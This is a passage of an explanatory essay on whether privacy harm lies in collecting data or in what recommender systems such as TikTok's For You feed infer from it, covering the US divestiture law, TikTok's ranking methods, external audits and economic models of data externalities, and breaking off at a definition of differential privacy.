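# Do consumers care about their data or about what can be inferred from it? Algorithmic recommendation and the TikTok ban

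## What is the difference between collecting data and inferring from it?

Social media companies collect data when they obtain and store information about their users, whether a person typed it in or a phone recorded it. They infer when their software draws conclusions that a person never stated, using that person's data and patterns in other people's. Most complaints about online privacy cover both, but some writers separate them and argue that the harm lies mostly in the inferences, and that people who seem careless with their data would object if they saw what software had concluded from it.

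The American dispute over TikTok raised the same question about a whole country's data. ByteDance, a Chinese company, owns TikTok, a short-video app. In August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or stop operating in the country. A federal court blocked him that September, and the Biden administration dropped the order in 2021. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (the divestiture law), which would ban TikTok in the US unless ByteDance sold its US business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump, back in office that month, repeatedly delayed enforcing it. In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC (the joint venture), took over the app's US data security and its feed.

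US officials worried about records that Beijing might obtain and about its influence over what Americans watch. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argued that the danger lay instead in what the app's algorithm has learned about Americans, and that a plan dealing only with data privacy and manipulated content would not reduce it.

### Provided, observed and inferred data

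*Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (European Data Protection Board, 2020) classifies the data that companies use to target people as provided, observed or inferred. This was a consultation draft, but the final version keeps the same three categories, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (2021).

Suppose a viewer has just had a baby but has told TikTok nothing about it. She never filled in a profile, and she doesn't search or comment. If she had written "mum of one" under her name, that would be provided data, which is information a person actively gives to the company. She can withhold it by leaving the box empty, as she has done.

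But late at night she finishes a clip about getting a newborn to sleep, replays it, and skips videos of dancing and football. The app records how long each video stayed on her screen, and those records are observed data. The Board's category of observed data covers whatever a person supplies just by using a service or device, including the phone's location and visits to outside websites that carry the company's tracking code. In the Board's wording she "provided" her viewing records too, though all she did was watch, and she could withhold them only by not watching.

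So far the company has only collected data. The Board gives a simple example of inference, in which the company records that a user watched a video and may then infer that the user enjoyed it. That inference may be wrong, since she may have put the phone down to pick up the baby. Concluding from the sleep clip that she is a new parent is a longer step. No single record shows it, and software can infer it only because many earlier viewers lingered on the same clips and turned out to have babies. Economists call this a data externality, because one person's data reveals something about another person. Her screen then fills with pram reviews and advertisements for nappies, although she never told the company about the baby. The Board lists this among the risks of targeting, because a company that infers what people have chosen not to disclose weakens their control over their own data.

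Firms were doing much the same before TikTok existed. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, recalls how the American retailer Target analysed its customers' purchases to find out which of them were pregnant. Part of the shock, she writes, was that the purchases seemed to have nothing to do with pregnancy. Chatbots can make inferences from even less. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe a woman who asks one to help her write an email requesting sick leave. She does not mention her job, her relationship with her manager or her illness, but the model can plausibly infer something about each. The paper distinguishes extracting the facts a user stated from deriving something unstated from those facts, and counts only the second as inference.

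Software can also draw inferences from earlier inferences. Nissenbaum's "food chain" ranks data as higher-order or lower-order relative to other data, with software building the higher from the lower. If software infers from watch records that a viewer is a new parent, that inference is higher-order than the records but lower-order than anything inferred from it, perhaps that the viewer is short of sleep or will soon want a bigger flat.

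A profile is the set of inferences that a service keeps about one person. Some entries may name things that exist independently of the profile, such as heart disease. Others are categories that the industry invented. Data brokers, which buy and sell personal data, have used the label "Rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. A profile may also contain no words at all. Nissenbaum points out that machine learning can group people for different treatment without using any concept, though she doesn't explore the consequences. The viewer could therefore get a new parent's videos even if the phrase "new parent" appears nowhere in the company's files, only numbers that produce the same result. To show her what the company has concluded, someone would have to put those numbers into words, and the words would be that person's interpretation.

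The software that picks her videos is a recommender system, which predicts how a person will respond to each item and chooses what to show. On TikTok, it fills the For You feed, the stream of videos on the app's main screen.

### Why people want information kept private

Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, distinguishes intrinsic from instrumental preferences and traces the distinction to the economist Gary Becker, who suggested in 1980 that people hold both. An intrinsic preference is a wish to keep information private for its own sake, whatever anyone does with it. Lin's example is the smart thermostat, which people find creepy because it tracks them at home even when they are doing nothing objectionable. An instrumental preference is a wish to keep information private because of what others may conclude from it or do with it. For example, a risky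 driver may refuse an insurer's tracking device because the insurer would charge him more if it knew how he drove.

Lin puts the two into one condition. A firm offers a payment *P* for a person's data. Let *c* be the person's intrinsic dislike of sharing, in dollars, and let Δ*T* be what she expects to lose from the firm's knowing her type, which is the discount it gives to everyone who declines minus the discount it would give her on the strength of her data. She shares if

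*P* > *c* + Δ*T*.

Suppose a shop offers the new mother $3 for her browsing history, and she would give up $2 to avoid being watched. People who refuse get $5 off a pram. If she expects the shop to infer that she will pay a high price and cut her discount to $1, then Δ*T* is $4, the right-hand side is $6, and she refuses. If she expects it to offer new parents $8 off, Δ*T* is minus $3, the right-hand side is minus $1, and she shares. Her dislike of being watched is the same $2 in both cases. Lin points out that the argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear holds only if *c* is zero for everybody.

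People can have intrinsic preferences about what is inferred from their data as well as about its collection. *Understanding Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising* (Jerath, Miller and Sokol, 2024) comes close to matching the intrinsic preference with collection and the instrumental one with inference. It ties the intrinsic part to tracking, meaning how closely an advertising system observes a person, and the instrumental part to targeting, meaning what the system does with the result. But a company can infer something and never act on it. The new mother may hate that a company has worked out she has a baby, even if no advertisement ever follows. Her wish to keep the baby private is then intrinsic, while her wish to keep the watch records private is instrumental, because she minds what they reveal. A finding that people have strong intrinsic preferences therefore does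 not by itself show that they mind collection more than inference.

Lin treats sensitivity to who receives the information as another instrumental preference, because different recipients will do different things with it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) treats the recipient as mattering in its own right. According to contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for sale. Changing any of these can change whether the flow is acceptable. The new mother can tell her midwife how the baby sleeps without breaking any norm, but the midwife would break one by selling the same facts to a nappy company. On this view, collecting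 data is not in itself a violation, but permission to hold the raw data does not cover everything that software can derive from it. If the norms let a company learn a person's sexual orientation only when the person posts it, then a company that infers it from a list of friends has broken them. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticises the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

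### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test has two parts. The first is that inference from data harms people much more than collection does. The second is that consumers care more about inference than about collection, or would if they could see the inferences. People often assert both together, but either can be true without the other.

Consumers can be harmed without being concerned. A shop's software might class the new mother as a customer who does not compare prices and charge her more for the pram. She loses money but never finds out, so she doesn't object. The legal scholar Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that privacy law should focus on harm and risk, because a regulator can learn nothing useful from the nature of the data alone. He counts risks from collection and transfer as well as from use, so he only partly supports the first part. But his argument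 is about what happens to people, and it would hold even if no consumer cared.

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, the philosopher Mainz (2022) describes a man, Jones, who bores his neighbour Tim with details of his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that truck very likely vote Republican, and concludes that Jones does too. Jones would rather Tim did not know. Mainz thinks Tim has not violated Jones's right to privacy, because he only reasoned from information he had obtained legitimately. If Mainz is right, Jones minds an inference that does not violate his right to privacy. But Mainz is defending only the drawing of the conclusion, not whatever Tim might do with it. The principle also covers only legitimately obtained information, and Mainz is willing to concede that much of what companies hold was not obtained that way. Someone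 who thinks the wrong lies in collection could therefore accept the argument and still condemn the feed.

The second part also has a weak and a strong form. A survey can test the weak form, that people mind inference more than collection. The strong form, that people would mind if they saw their profiles, is harder to test. It requires showing people their profiles, because indifference among those who have never seen them does not count against the claim.

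There are three other possible answers. The first is that people may mind the collection itself, as with Lin's thermostat. A researcher could test this by describing to the new mother an app that logs every second she watches but infers nothing from the log and shows everybody the same videos. If her discomfort hardly drops, the logging was what bothered her. Jerath and colleagues designed their experiments along these lines, varying both how much an advertising system tracks people and how finely it targets them. However, respondents may not believe a company that promises to do nothing with its records, so what looks like dislike of being watched may be suspicion of later use.

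Perhaps consumers care most about who receives the information. To test this, a study would keep the records and the conclusion the same and change the recipient, from the midwife to TikTok, an advertiser, an insurer or a foreign government. Large changes in consumers' reactions would favour this answer. Nissenbaum finds such a reaction in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that acquired Facebook users' data. People were outraged partly about consent and partly about which company got the data. TikTok offers another test. If Americans worried about the app under ByteDance but stopped worrying once the joint venture ran the feed, with the same kind of software drawing the same conclusions, then they objected more to Beijing's involvement than to inference.

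The remaining possibility is that people care little either way. Its supporters point to the privacy paradox, the gap between the concern people express and the little they do to protect themselves. But this behaviour is hard to interpret. In Lin's condition, a person with a large *c* still shares when *P* is large enough, and a free app she enjoys every night is a large *P*. She may also not know what the company has inferred about her, or may see no way to refuse short of deleting the app. Indifference would be a convincing explanation if people read their own profiles, could switch the inferences off without losing anything, and left them on. If people who had been relaxed about their data switched the inferences off as soon as they read their profiles, but would not have done so on seeing a plain list of the videos they had watched, that would favour the claim about inference.

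## How does TikTok's feed work out what a person wants?

The new mother never told TikTok about her baby, yet her For You feed filled with prams. Most of what outsiders know about how that happens comes from ByteDance and TikTok. TikTok publishes a description of its recommender system for users. In 2021 the New York Times obtained an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written to explain the system to nontechnical colleagues. A company spokeswoman confirmed it was genuine, and according to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*, it had already been circulating publicly for a year. The most technical account is *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), in which ByteDance engineers describe a recommender system they built and tested.

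All three sources have gaps. TikTok's description contains no numbers, the engineers simplified the leaked document on purpose, and the Monolith paper never mentions TikTok.

### From one video to the next

The system starts with records of what the viewer does. In its introduction for users, TikTok lists the videos she has watched, finished, liked, shared or skipped, the accounts she follows, her region, and her phone's language and operating system. TikTok's one-page leaflet *Control your scroll* adds her searches and how long she watched each video. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong signal, and living in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one. Phone settings count for less because people don't choose them to show what they like. A new user can pick some interests, such as pets or travel. If she doesn't, she gets generally popular videos,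 and her first likes, comments and replays start to personalise her feed.

Next, the system retrieves a large number of candidate videos that have passed moderation. TikTok doesn't explain how it picks them. Recommender systems of this size usually make a quick, rough selection first, because running the full prediction on every video would take too long. TikTok's probably does the same, but that is a guess.

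For each candidate video, the system then estimates how likely the viewer is to like it, share it, comment on it, finish it, skip it, follow its creator, tap its soundtrack, mark it "Not Interested", or watch for a certain length of time. Liu and colleagues describe a ByteDance model with the same structure, in which separate branches, called towers, each predict one kind of behaviour.

The system then combines these predictions into one score per video. The leaked document contains a formula for this, which Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, reproduces from a newsletter:

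score = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play)

The formula comes without definitions, but *P* presumably means a probability, *E* an expected number of seconds, and *V* the value the company puts on each response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 10, a comment 20, a second of playtime 0.1 and a play 1. The new mother has a 5% chance of liking a clip about newborn sleep, a 1% chance of commenting and an 80% chance of playing it, and the system expects her to watch for 30 seconds. The clip scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 3 + 0.8 = 4.5. She has a 10% chance of liking a dance video and a 2% chance of commenting, but only a 30% chance of playing it, and the system expects her to watch for eight seconds. The video scores 1 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.5, so she sees the sleep clip. If the company gave playtime no value, the dance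 video would score higher, with 1.7 against 1.5.

So the feed shows what a user wants only as the values in the equation define it, and TikTok has not published those values. According to the leaked document, the "ultimate goal" is more daily users, which the company pursues through retention and time spent in the app. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, the New York Times report on the document, lists four aims for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The real equation is much more complicated than the printed one, according to a passage of the document quoted by Gizmodo.

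TikTok adjusts the list of highest-scoring videos before showing it. If two videos are too alike, for example because they use the same sound, the system replaces one with something different. Other rules exclude videos from users under 16 and make sure some come from creators in the viewer's region. TikTok also adds videos outside the viewer's known interests, partly to find out what else people like.

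Her response to the next video then changes the model itself. This kind of model contains network weights, which apply to everybody, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual users and videos. In Monolith, one log records her action and another holds the details used to make the prediction. Software joins them into a training example, and training adjusts the weights and embeddings so that the prediction would have been closer to what she did. The updated embeddings go to the live system every few minutes. The weights change more slowly, so the engineers send them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

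Liu and colleagues say speed matters because a user's enthusiasm for a topic can shift from one minute to the next. They tested how much it helps on a public dataset of advertising clicks, using a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks an advertisement someone clicked above one that nobody clicked. The gains were small. A model updated every half hour scored 79.80%, against 79.66% with updates every five hours and about 79.4% with none. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, continuous training raised the measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

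Whether TikTok runs on Monolith has to be inferred. Liu and colleagues name only one product that uses it, BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. They mention ranking short videos as a use for such systems, and it would be odd for ByteDance to keep its best design out of its biggest app, but they don't say that TikTok uses Monolith.

The algorithm's design may matter less than the data. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the leaked document, called the engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", as quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to huge volumes of data, highly engaged users, and a setting in which people are happy to watch whatever the software picks. If he is right, the quality of the inferences depends mostly on how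 much behaviour the company records, so limiting collection would also limit inference.

### How a feed can act on a trait that nobody has labelled

Embeddings let the system treat the new mother as a new parent without any record that she is one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each embedding has only two numbers. The newborn sleep clip is (0.9, 0.1), a pram review is (0.8, 0.2) and a dance video is (0.1, 0.9). Her own embedding starts at (0.5, 0.5). To predict her interest in a video, the system multiplies her first number by the video's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results. Her predicted interest starts at 0.5 for all three videos.

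She then finishes the sleep clip and skips some dance videos, and training changes her numbers to (0.8, 0.2). Her result for the sleep clip rises to 0.74, and her result for the dance video falls to 0.26. Her result for the pram review rises to 0.68, though she has never seen a video about prams, because its numbers are close to those of the sleep clip. They are close because earlier viewers who finished one tended to finish the other. TikTok describes the same process, saying that if another user has engaged with two of the videos she engaged with, the system may predict that she will engage with a third that the other user liked. This is an example of the data externality described in the last section.

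Real embeddings are much longer. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 numbers per list in a sample calculation, and their production models are usually several terabytes. They give each user a separate list, while older systems save memory by letting some users share one. When Liu and colleagues imitated that approach on a public set of film ratings, it affected about 8% of user IDs and made the predictions worse. Monolith does drop the lists of people who have been inactive for long enough, and it doesn't create one for an ID that has appeared only a few times.

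Nobody decides in advance that the first number will mean "parent". It might mix parenthood with being awake at three in the morning, or with liking soft voices. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such unlabelled groupings. An AI model that processes pictures and sound turned each of 2.65 million TikTok videos into a list of 100 numbers. Measured by these numbers, two video-gaming clips were 28 units apart, while a clip from a music event was more than 57 units from either. Software then sorted all the videos into 100 groups by distance alone.

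People looked at the groups and named them only afterwards. Most of the groups made sense, such as pets, or influencers interviewing people in the street, but twelve did not, including one that mixed couples with games like Minecraft. When 22 volunteers were shown two pairs of videos, they picked out the pair from a single group 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These embeddings came from the content of the videos, whereas Monolith's come from what users do, so the groups won't be the same as TikTok's. But they show that software can sort videos consistently without a name for what the videos in each group have in common.

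### How much five videos reveal

To estimate how sure anyone could be about the baby from watch records alone, suppose that 2% of users are new parents. Suppose also that a new parent has a 60% chance of finishing a baby-care video and anyone else has a 20% chance. These numbers are invented.

Before she watches anything, the odds that a random viewer is a new parent are 2 to 98. Each finished video multiplies the odds by three, provided that each one is independent evidence, meaning that among new parents, and among everyone else, finishing one video doesn't make finishing the next any more likely. After five videos:

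odds = (2 ÷ 98) × 3⁵ ≈ 4.96, and probability = 4.96 ÷ 5.96 ≈ 83%.

The probability that she is a new parent rises from 2% to about 6% after she finishes one video, then to 16%, 36%, 62% and 83% after the next four. New parents skip 40% of these videos and other people skip 80%, so each skip halves the odds. If she finished five and skipped two, the probability would be about 55%.

The 83% depends heavily on treating each video as independent evidence, which it isn't in real viewing. For example, one in twenty of the people who are not new parents might like baby videos anyway, because they are midwives or grandparents or find the videos soothing. If they finish 60% of them, as new parents do, and the rest finish about 18%, the average for people who are not new parents is still 20%. Finishing any one video still triples the odds that someone is a new parent, but finishing five raises the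 odds much less than before.

If 100,000 users, 2,000 of them new parents, each see the same five baby videos, about 156 of the parents finish all five. If the other 98,000 users finished each video independently, only 31 of them would finish all five, so a user who did would have an 83% chance of being a new parent (156 out of 187). But some of the others are fans of baby videos, and including them raises the 31 to 398 and lowers the probability to 28%. After the first video or two, finishing more of them mostly confirms that the viewer likes baby videos, which the system had already detected. A signal that separates parents from fans, such as a search for nursery places, would be more useful.

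Whether a viewer is a parent or just likes baby videos makes little difference to the feed's recommendations, since both will watch the next baby video. The difference matters when someone treats the inference that she is a parent as a fact about her, and much of the argument about harm starts there.

Real behaviour is also noisier than the example. Masood and colleagues used 3.9 million viewings to predict whether a user would watch more than 10% of a given video. Their best model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and information about the videos' content added only three percentage points. TikTok has far more data, so its software can do at least this well. People also skip for reasons other than dislike. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and found that people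 deliberately use skips and clicks to steer their feeds. Some skip videos they enjoy because they want a change.

### What the audits found

Researchers outside TikTok have tried to measure how much of a feed depends on what the user did before. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used viewing histories that 347 users had requested from TikTok and donated. It analysed the first 1,000 recommended videos for each of the 220 users who had at least that many. It counted a video as personalised if it passed any of seven tests, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end.

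A little over half the videos passed at least one of the seven tests. Some matches happen by chance, and 20% of videos still passed when the researchers shuffled them between users. They concluded that past interests explain between 30% and 50% of the feed. This estimate is rough because hashtags are a poor guide to content. Masood and colleagues found two videos tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food colouring. A video that fails all seven tests may still have been recommended because of something in the person's embedding that no hashtag describes.

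Vombatkere and colleagues also concluded that likes and follows drive personalisation most. They compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds to the quarter with the least. The first group had liked 14% of their videos, and 30% of the videos in their feeds came from accounts they followed. For the second group, the figures were 3% and 2%. But the study used likes and follows to help decide which videos counted as personalised, so a person who liked a lot of videos was bound to score higher.

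Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat that work and an earlier audit by Boeker and Urman, and got different results. They ran pairs of automated accounts on TikTok's website in January and February 2025. One account in each pair behaved neutrally, and the other watched certain videos for longer, liked them or followed their creators. Watching was the strongest signal, and following creators was the next strongest. Liking made a feed more personal only when the account liked videos on chosen topics rather than at random. Watching only part of a video on a chosen topic made little difference, and playing it twice had only slightly more effect. Playing it four times clearly increased the share of such videos in the feed.

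This result may rest on an unfair comparison between likes and watching, because the recommender system may never have received the likes. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records on their automated accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true for ordinary people who used only the website.

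Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran the phone app on simulated devices instead of using the website. They cloned accounts by recording the messages the app sent to TikTok about which videos an account had watched, then sending the same messages from new accounts that had watched nothing. Four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than fresh accounts did. Because the clones had random email addresses, no contacts and no likes, this is the best evidence so far that watch records alone are enough to personalise a feed.

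Personalisation was also quick. Kaplan and colleagues had accounts search for a topic, watch 25 of the results, and then watch every video on that topic in their feed. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 44.5% of what the cooking accounts were shown, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%, and for fitness 38% and 1.5%.

Masood and colleagues collected viewing histories from 100 real users and found that a person typically spent about half of their daily viewing time on just five of their 100 groups of videos. On average, four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the top five groups accounted for only about a fifth of viewing time. Over the months, the videos in people's feeds had fewer likes on average, while people spent more time in the app. This suggests that the feed moved from generally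 popular videos to ones that suited the individual.

They also found that liking a video didn't immediately bring more of the same, contrary to common belief. The 10, 50 or 100 videos after a like were less similar to the liked video than the ones before it, and sharing gave the same result. People seem to press "like" during a run of similar videos, after which the feed moves on. This is compatible with the minute-by-minute updates in Monolith, because people in the study saw about 330 videos a day, so one like is weak evidence, and TikTok deliberately spaces out similar videos. Likes could also have a slower effect over days that doesn't show up in the next 100 videos.

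### Whether users can change the feed

TikTok offers a "Not Interested" button, keyword filters and a refresh that resets the feed. Kaplan and colleagues compared the button with skipping videos, using clones of an account that had been watching cooking videos. When the clones kept watching cooking videos, 30.5% of the next videos were about cooking. The share fell to 16% when they skipped them and to 4.75% when they pressed "Not Interested", which was statistically no different from the share for an account with no such history. In fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and betting, the button usually worked better than skipping. It is also hard to find, since users have to hold a finger on the video or look in the "Share" menu.

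After 200 videos of this, some of the accounts went back to watching the topic. For accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. For accounts that had pressed the button, it returned in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The experiment doesn't establish whether TikTok kept its old inference or quickly made a new one, because it didn't include a new account that started watching the topic for the first time. The button changes what people see, but nobody outside the company has shown that it removes anything from the profile.

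In December 2022, TikTok announced a feature that gives reasons for a recommendation (*Learn why a video is recommended For You*, 2022). A 2024 audit by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou found eight standard reasons. According to *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026), the audit concluded that these were often unrelated to what the user had done. TikTok told some accounts that they had commented on a similar video when they had never commented on anything. Users can't find out from the feature what TikTok has inferred about them.

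### Why the audits disagree

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat the earlier audits. The code for one was missing essential parts, and the link to the other's code was dead. In one of the earlier designs, accounts watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of the rest, which would have signalled to TikTok that they preferred the other videos. TikTok had also changed, with about one item in four now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream. It banned five of the automated accounts during the study and another 15 afterwards.

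The choice of measure could also change a finding. When Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries by the proportion of hashtags they shared, location seemed to have an enormous effect. When they counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common, most of the difference disappeared. In their audit, two accounts that behaved identically got feeds with only 10% similarity, compared with 35% in the earlier audit, so real effects are harder to distinguish from noise.

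Studies that sample videos directly have a similar problem. Jeon and colleagues ran the same hashtag and keyword searches for a month with TikTok's official research tool and two others, and the tools returned videos of substantially different age and popularity. Independent researchers have no full record of the platform to check the results against. The system also keeps changing, so each audit describes it only as it was at the time of the study. Masood and colleagues finished collecting their data before January 2026, when the joint venture took over the US feed, so their results describe the version that ByteDance ran.

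## Is the harm in the data or in the inference?

TikTok now holds a log of what the new mother watched and the numbers it uses to fill her feed with prams. Either could hurt her. A former partner who got hold of the log could see, without any analysis, that she is awake at three every morning. An insurer would care more about what software can infer from the log. Several legal scholars and philosophers think such inferences cause most of the harm, because software can infer sensitive facts from harmless ones, even about people who never shared anything.

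### The argument that inference does the harm

Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive data, such as records of health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Solove thinks these lists can't work, because software can draw sensitive conclusions from data that isn't on them. For example, a company might infer that a woman has postnatal depression because she watches sleep clips in the middle of the night for six weeks. If the law doesn't protect her viewing history, the company can learn about her health without a medical record. But if the law protects all data that could support a sensitive conclusion, then nearly all personal data is sensitive and most organisations are already breaking the law. Solove therefore prefers to regulate harm and risk.

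Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that being careful with personal data doesn't help people much, because they can't know in advance which facts to guard. A fact that looks irrelevant may turn out to predict something. A company can also find patterns in other people's data and apply them to someone who was never in the dataset. She calls the result "information that might be about you" and argues that laws about a person's own data don't cover it.

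In a 2021 review for the online journal Jotwell, the law professor Paul Ohm discusses a draft of Solow-Niederman's article and compares Target with Clearview AI. Target studied customers who had chosen to shop there. Clearview copied millions of photographs from Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo to build a face-recognition service for law enforcement agencies. The people in the photographs had no dealings with Clearview and so never had a chance to refuse. But the Clearview example also counts against the view that collection matters little, because the company could identify people only after it had copied the photographs. Ohm reports that Solow-Niederman herself suggests Facebook could have used an American anti-hacking law to stop the copying.

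In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) explains how people who don't mind sharing their data determine what a company can predict about those who don't share theirs. Some Facebook users state their sexual orientation on their profiles. Even a small percentage of more than two billion users is several million people, enough to train a model that predicts orientation from "likes". Facebook could then run the model on everyone else, including people who left the box empty on purpose. Training requires only pairs of likes and orientations, not names, so the company can promise to anonymise the data and still train the model.

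The philosopher Mühlhoff defines a violation of "predictive privacy" as predicting personal information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be right. Smokers as a group get cancer more often, but treating one smoker as a future cancer patient is a guess about her, and she bears the consequences whether or not she falls ill. He thinks prediction is now a bigger threat than the theft of confidential records or the unmasking of anonymous ones, because a company can apply a finished model to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

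Under his condition about unequal treatment, the harm comes from what somebody does with an inference. Tim, the data scientist who worked out from a pickup truck that his neighbour votes Republican, would not violate predictive privacy unless he might treat the neighbour differently because of it. Aggarwal (2024) concludes that regulators should target harmful uses rather than inferences as such, because the same inferences can also bring benefits. A company that guesses a mother is sleeping badly could show her a helpline or charge her more for a pram.

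Deleting one's records gives little protection against all this. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (Cofone, 2026) explains why, using the example of data brokers whose files help abusers find their victims. A woman may persuade every broker to delete her records, but the brokers' software keeps the patterns it learned from a whole population. The invented figures from the last section show how small the effect of one deletion is. Of 2,000 new parents, 1,200 finished a given baby video. If one of those 1,200 deletes her record, 1,199 of the remaining 1,999 finished it, and the rate that the software relies on falls from 60% to 59.98%.

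Cofone also points out that a wrong inference can be dangerous. An abuser with five possible addresses, one of them correct, can find a victim more easily than an abuser with none. Anyone who wants to hurt a woman can use a false inference that she has had an abortion.

However, a model can't distinguish a person from anyone else without some data about her. The chance that the mother was a new parent stayed at 2% until she finished her first baby video. The stalker in Cofone's article finds his victim through her device's location signals or other people's pictures and posts, which are still records of her even if she didn't supply them. His argument strongly supports the claim that people can't stop inference by managing their own data. It gives much weaker support to the claim that collection doesn't matter, since a company with no data about her from any source could infer very little.

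### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market with the data externality, in which a platform offers people money or a free service in return for their data. The result gives a reason why people might hand over their data cheaply even though they care a lot about privacy.

Take two sisters and one trait, how much each would spend on a pram. Score the trait so that the average is 0 and the variance, a measure of the platform's uncertainty, is 1. Suppose the sisters' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the platform knows the older sister's score exactly, its best guess for the younger one is 0.8 times that score, and the variance that remains is

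1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

The platform has removed 64% of its uncertainty about the younger sister, who has shared nothing. Her own data can remove only the remaining 36%, so the platform will pay less for it and she has less reason to protect it.

In the paper, the platform never learns a score exactly. Each person's data is her true score plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. If the sisters' scores were unrelated, each one's data would remove half the uncertainty about her. With a correlation of 0.8, the older sister's data removes 32% of the uncertainty about the younger, and the younger sister's own data then removes only another 27.5 percentage points. The platform offers each sister just enough to make her indifferent between selling and refusing. If both value privacy equally, that price is

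*v* × (2 − ρ²)² ÷ (2 × (4 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation and *v* is the value a sister puts on her privacy, with the platform's own gain from the same information set at 1. If *v* is 1, the price falls from 0.50 with no correlation to about 0.28 with a correlation of 0.8.

Now suppose that each sister values her privacy at 2, twice what the information is worth to the platform. Their data shouldn't be sold, but the platform can still buy it at a profit. It pays each sister 0.55. Their combined data removes about 60% of the uncertainty about each of them, a privacy loss of 1.19, so each ends up 0.64 worse off. If the younger sister refuses while the older one sells, the older one's data still causes the younger a privacy loss of 0.64, and she gets no payment, so refusing doesn't help her. When both sell, the sisters lose 1.28 in total and the platform gains 0.09.

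This outcome depends on each sister expecting the other to sell. If each expected the other to refuse, both would turn down 0.55, because selling would then cost 1.00. The model assumes that the platform gets whichever of the two outcomes it prefers. That is a fair assumption for an app with a billion users who already share their data, since a newcomer could not reasonably expect everyone else to stop.

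Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the harm depends on whether the people who care most about privacy resemble everybody else. If they don't, the market works well. If they resemble people who care little about privacy, they are harmed when those people share their data, and closing the market can make people better off overall. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. The paper proposes an intermediary that would remove whatever correlates with other people from each person's data before passing it on. That wouldn't work for a feed like TikTok's, because the recommender system relies on those correlations.

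The privacy paradox could therefore come from people who care a great deal about privacy but see little left to protect. The model can't show whether real users are like that, because it would also predict low prices if people were indifferent to privacy, in which case sharing would do no harm.

The model also doesn't show that people mind inference more than collection, because it assumes this. The sisters dislike only an accurate estimate of their scores. The model has no equivalent of Lin's *c*, the dislike of being watched regardless of what anyone learns from it. If the younger sister would pay $2 just to avoid being recorded, the older sister's data would not reduce that amount.

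Other people's data can also benefit a consumer. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm that passes on information about its customers, which other sellers use to set prices for people who never dealt with the firm. It finds that such a person may gain or lose, depending on which side of a pricing threshold she is on.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that asking for consent doesn't solve the sisters' problem, because the older one validly agreed to share her own data. It proposes three remedies that act on inference: forbidding inferential use, removing correlated data, and differential privacy. But removing correlated data means keeping less data, which is close to a limit on collection. Differential privacy would not help the younger sister much, for a reason that is also the best objection to treating inference as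 a privacy violation.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing what a dataset shows about people in general without exposing anyone in it. Analysts usually meet it by adding random noise to their results. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one person's record. An analysis *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

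Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

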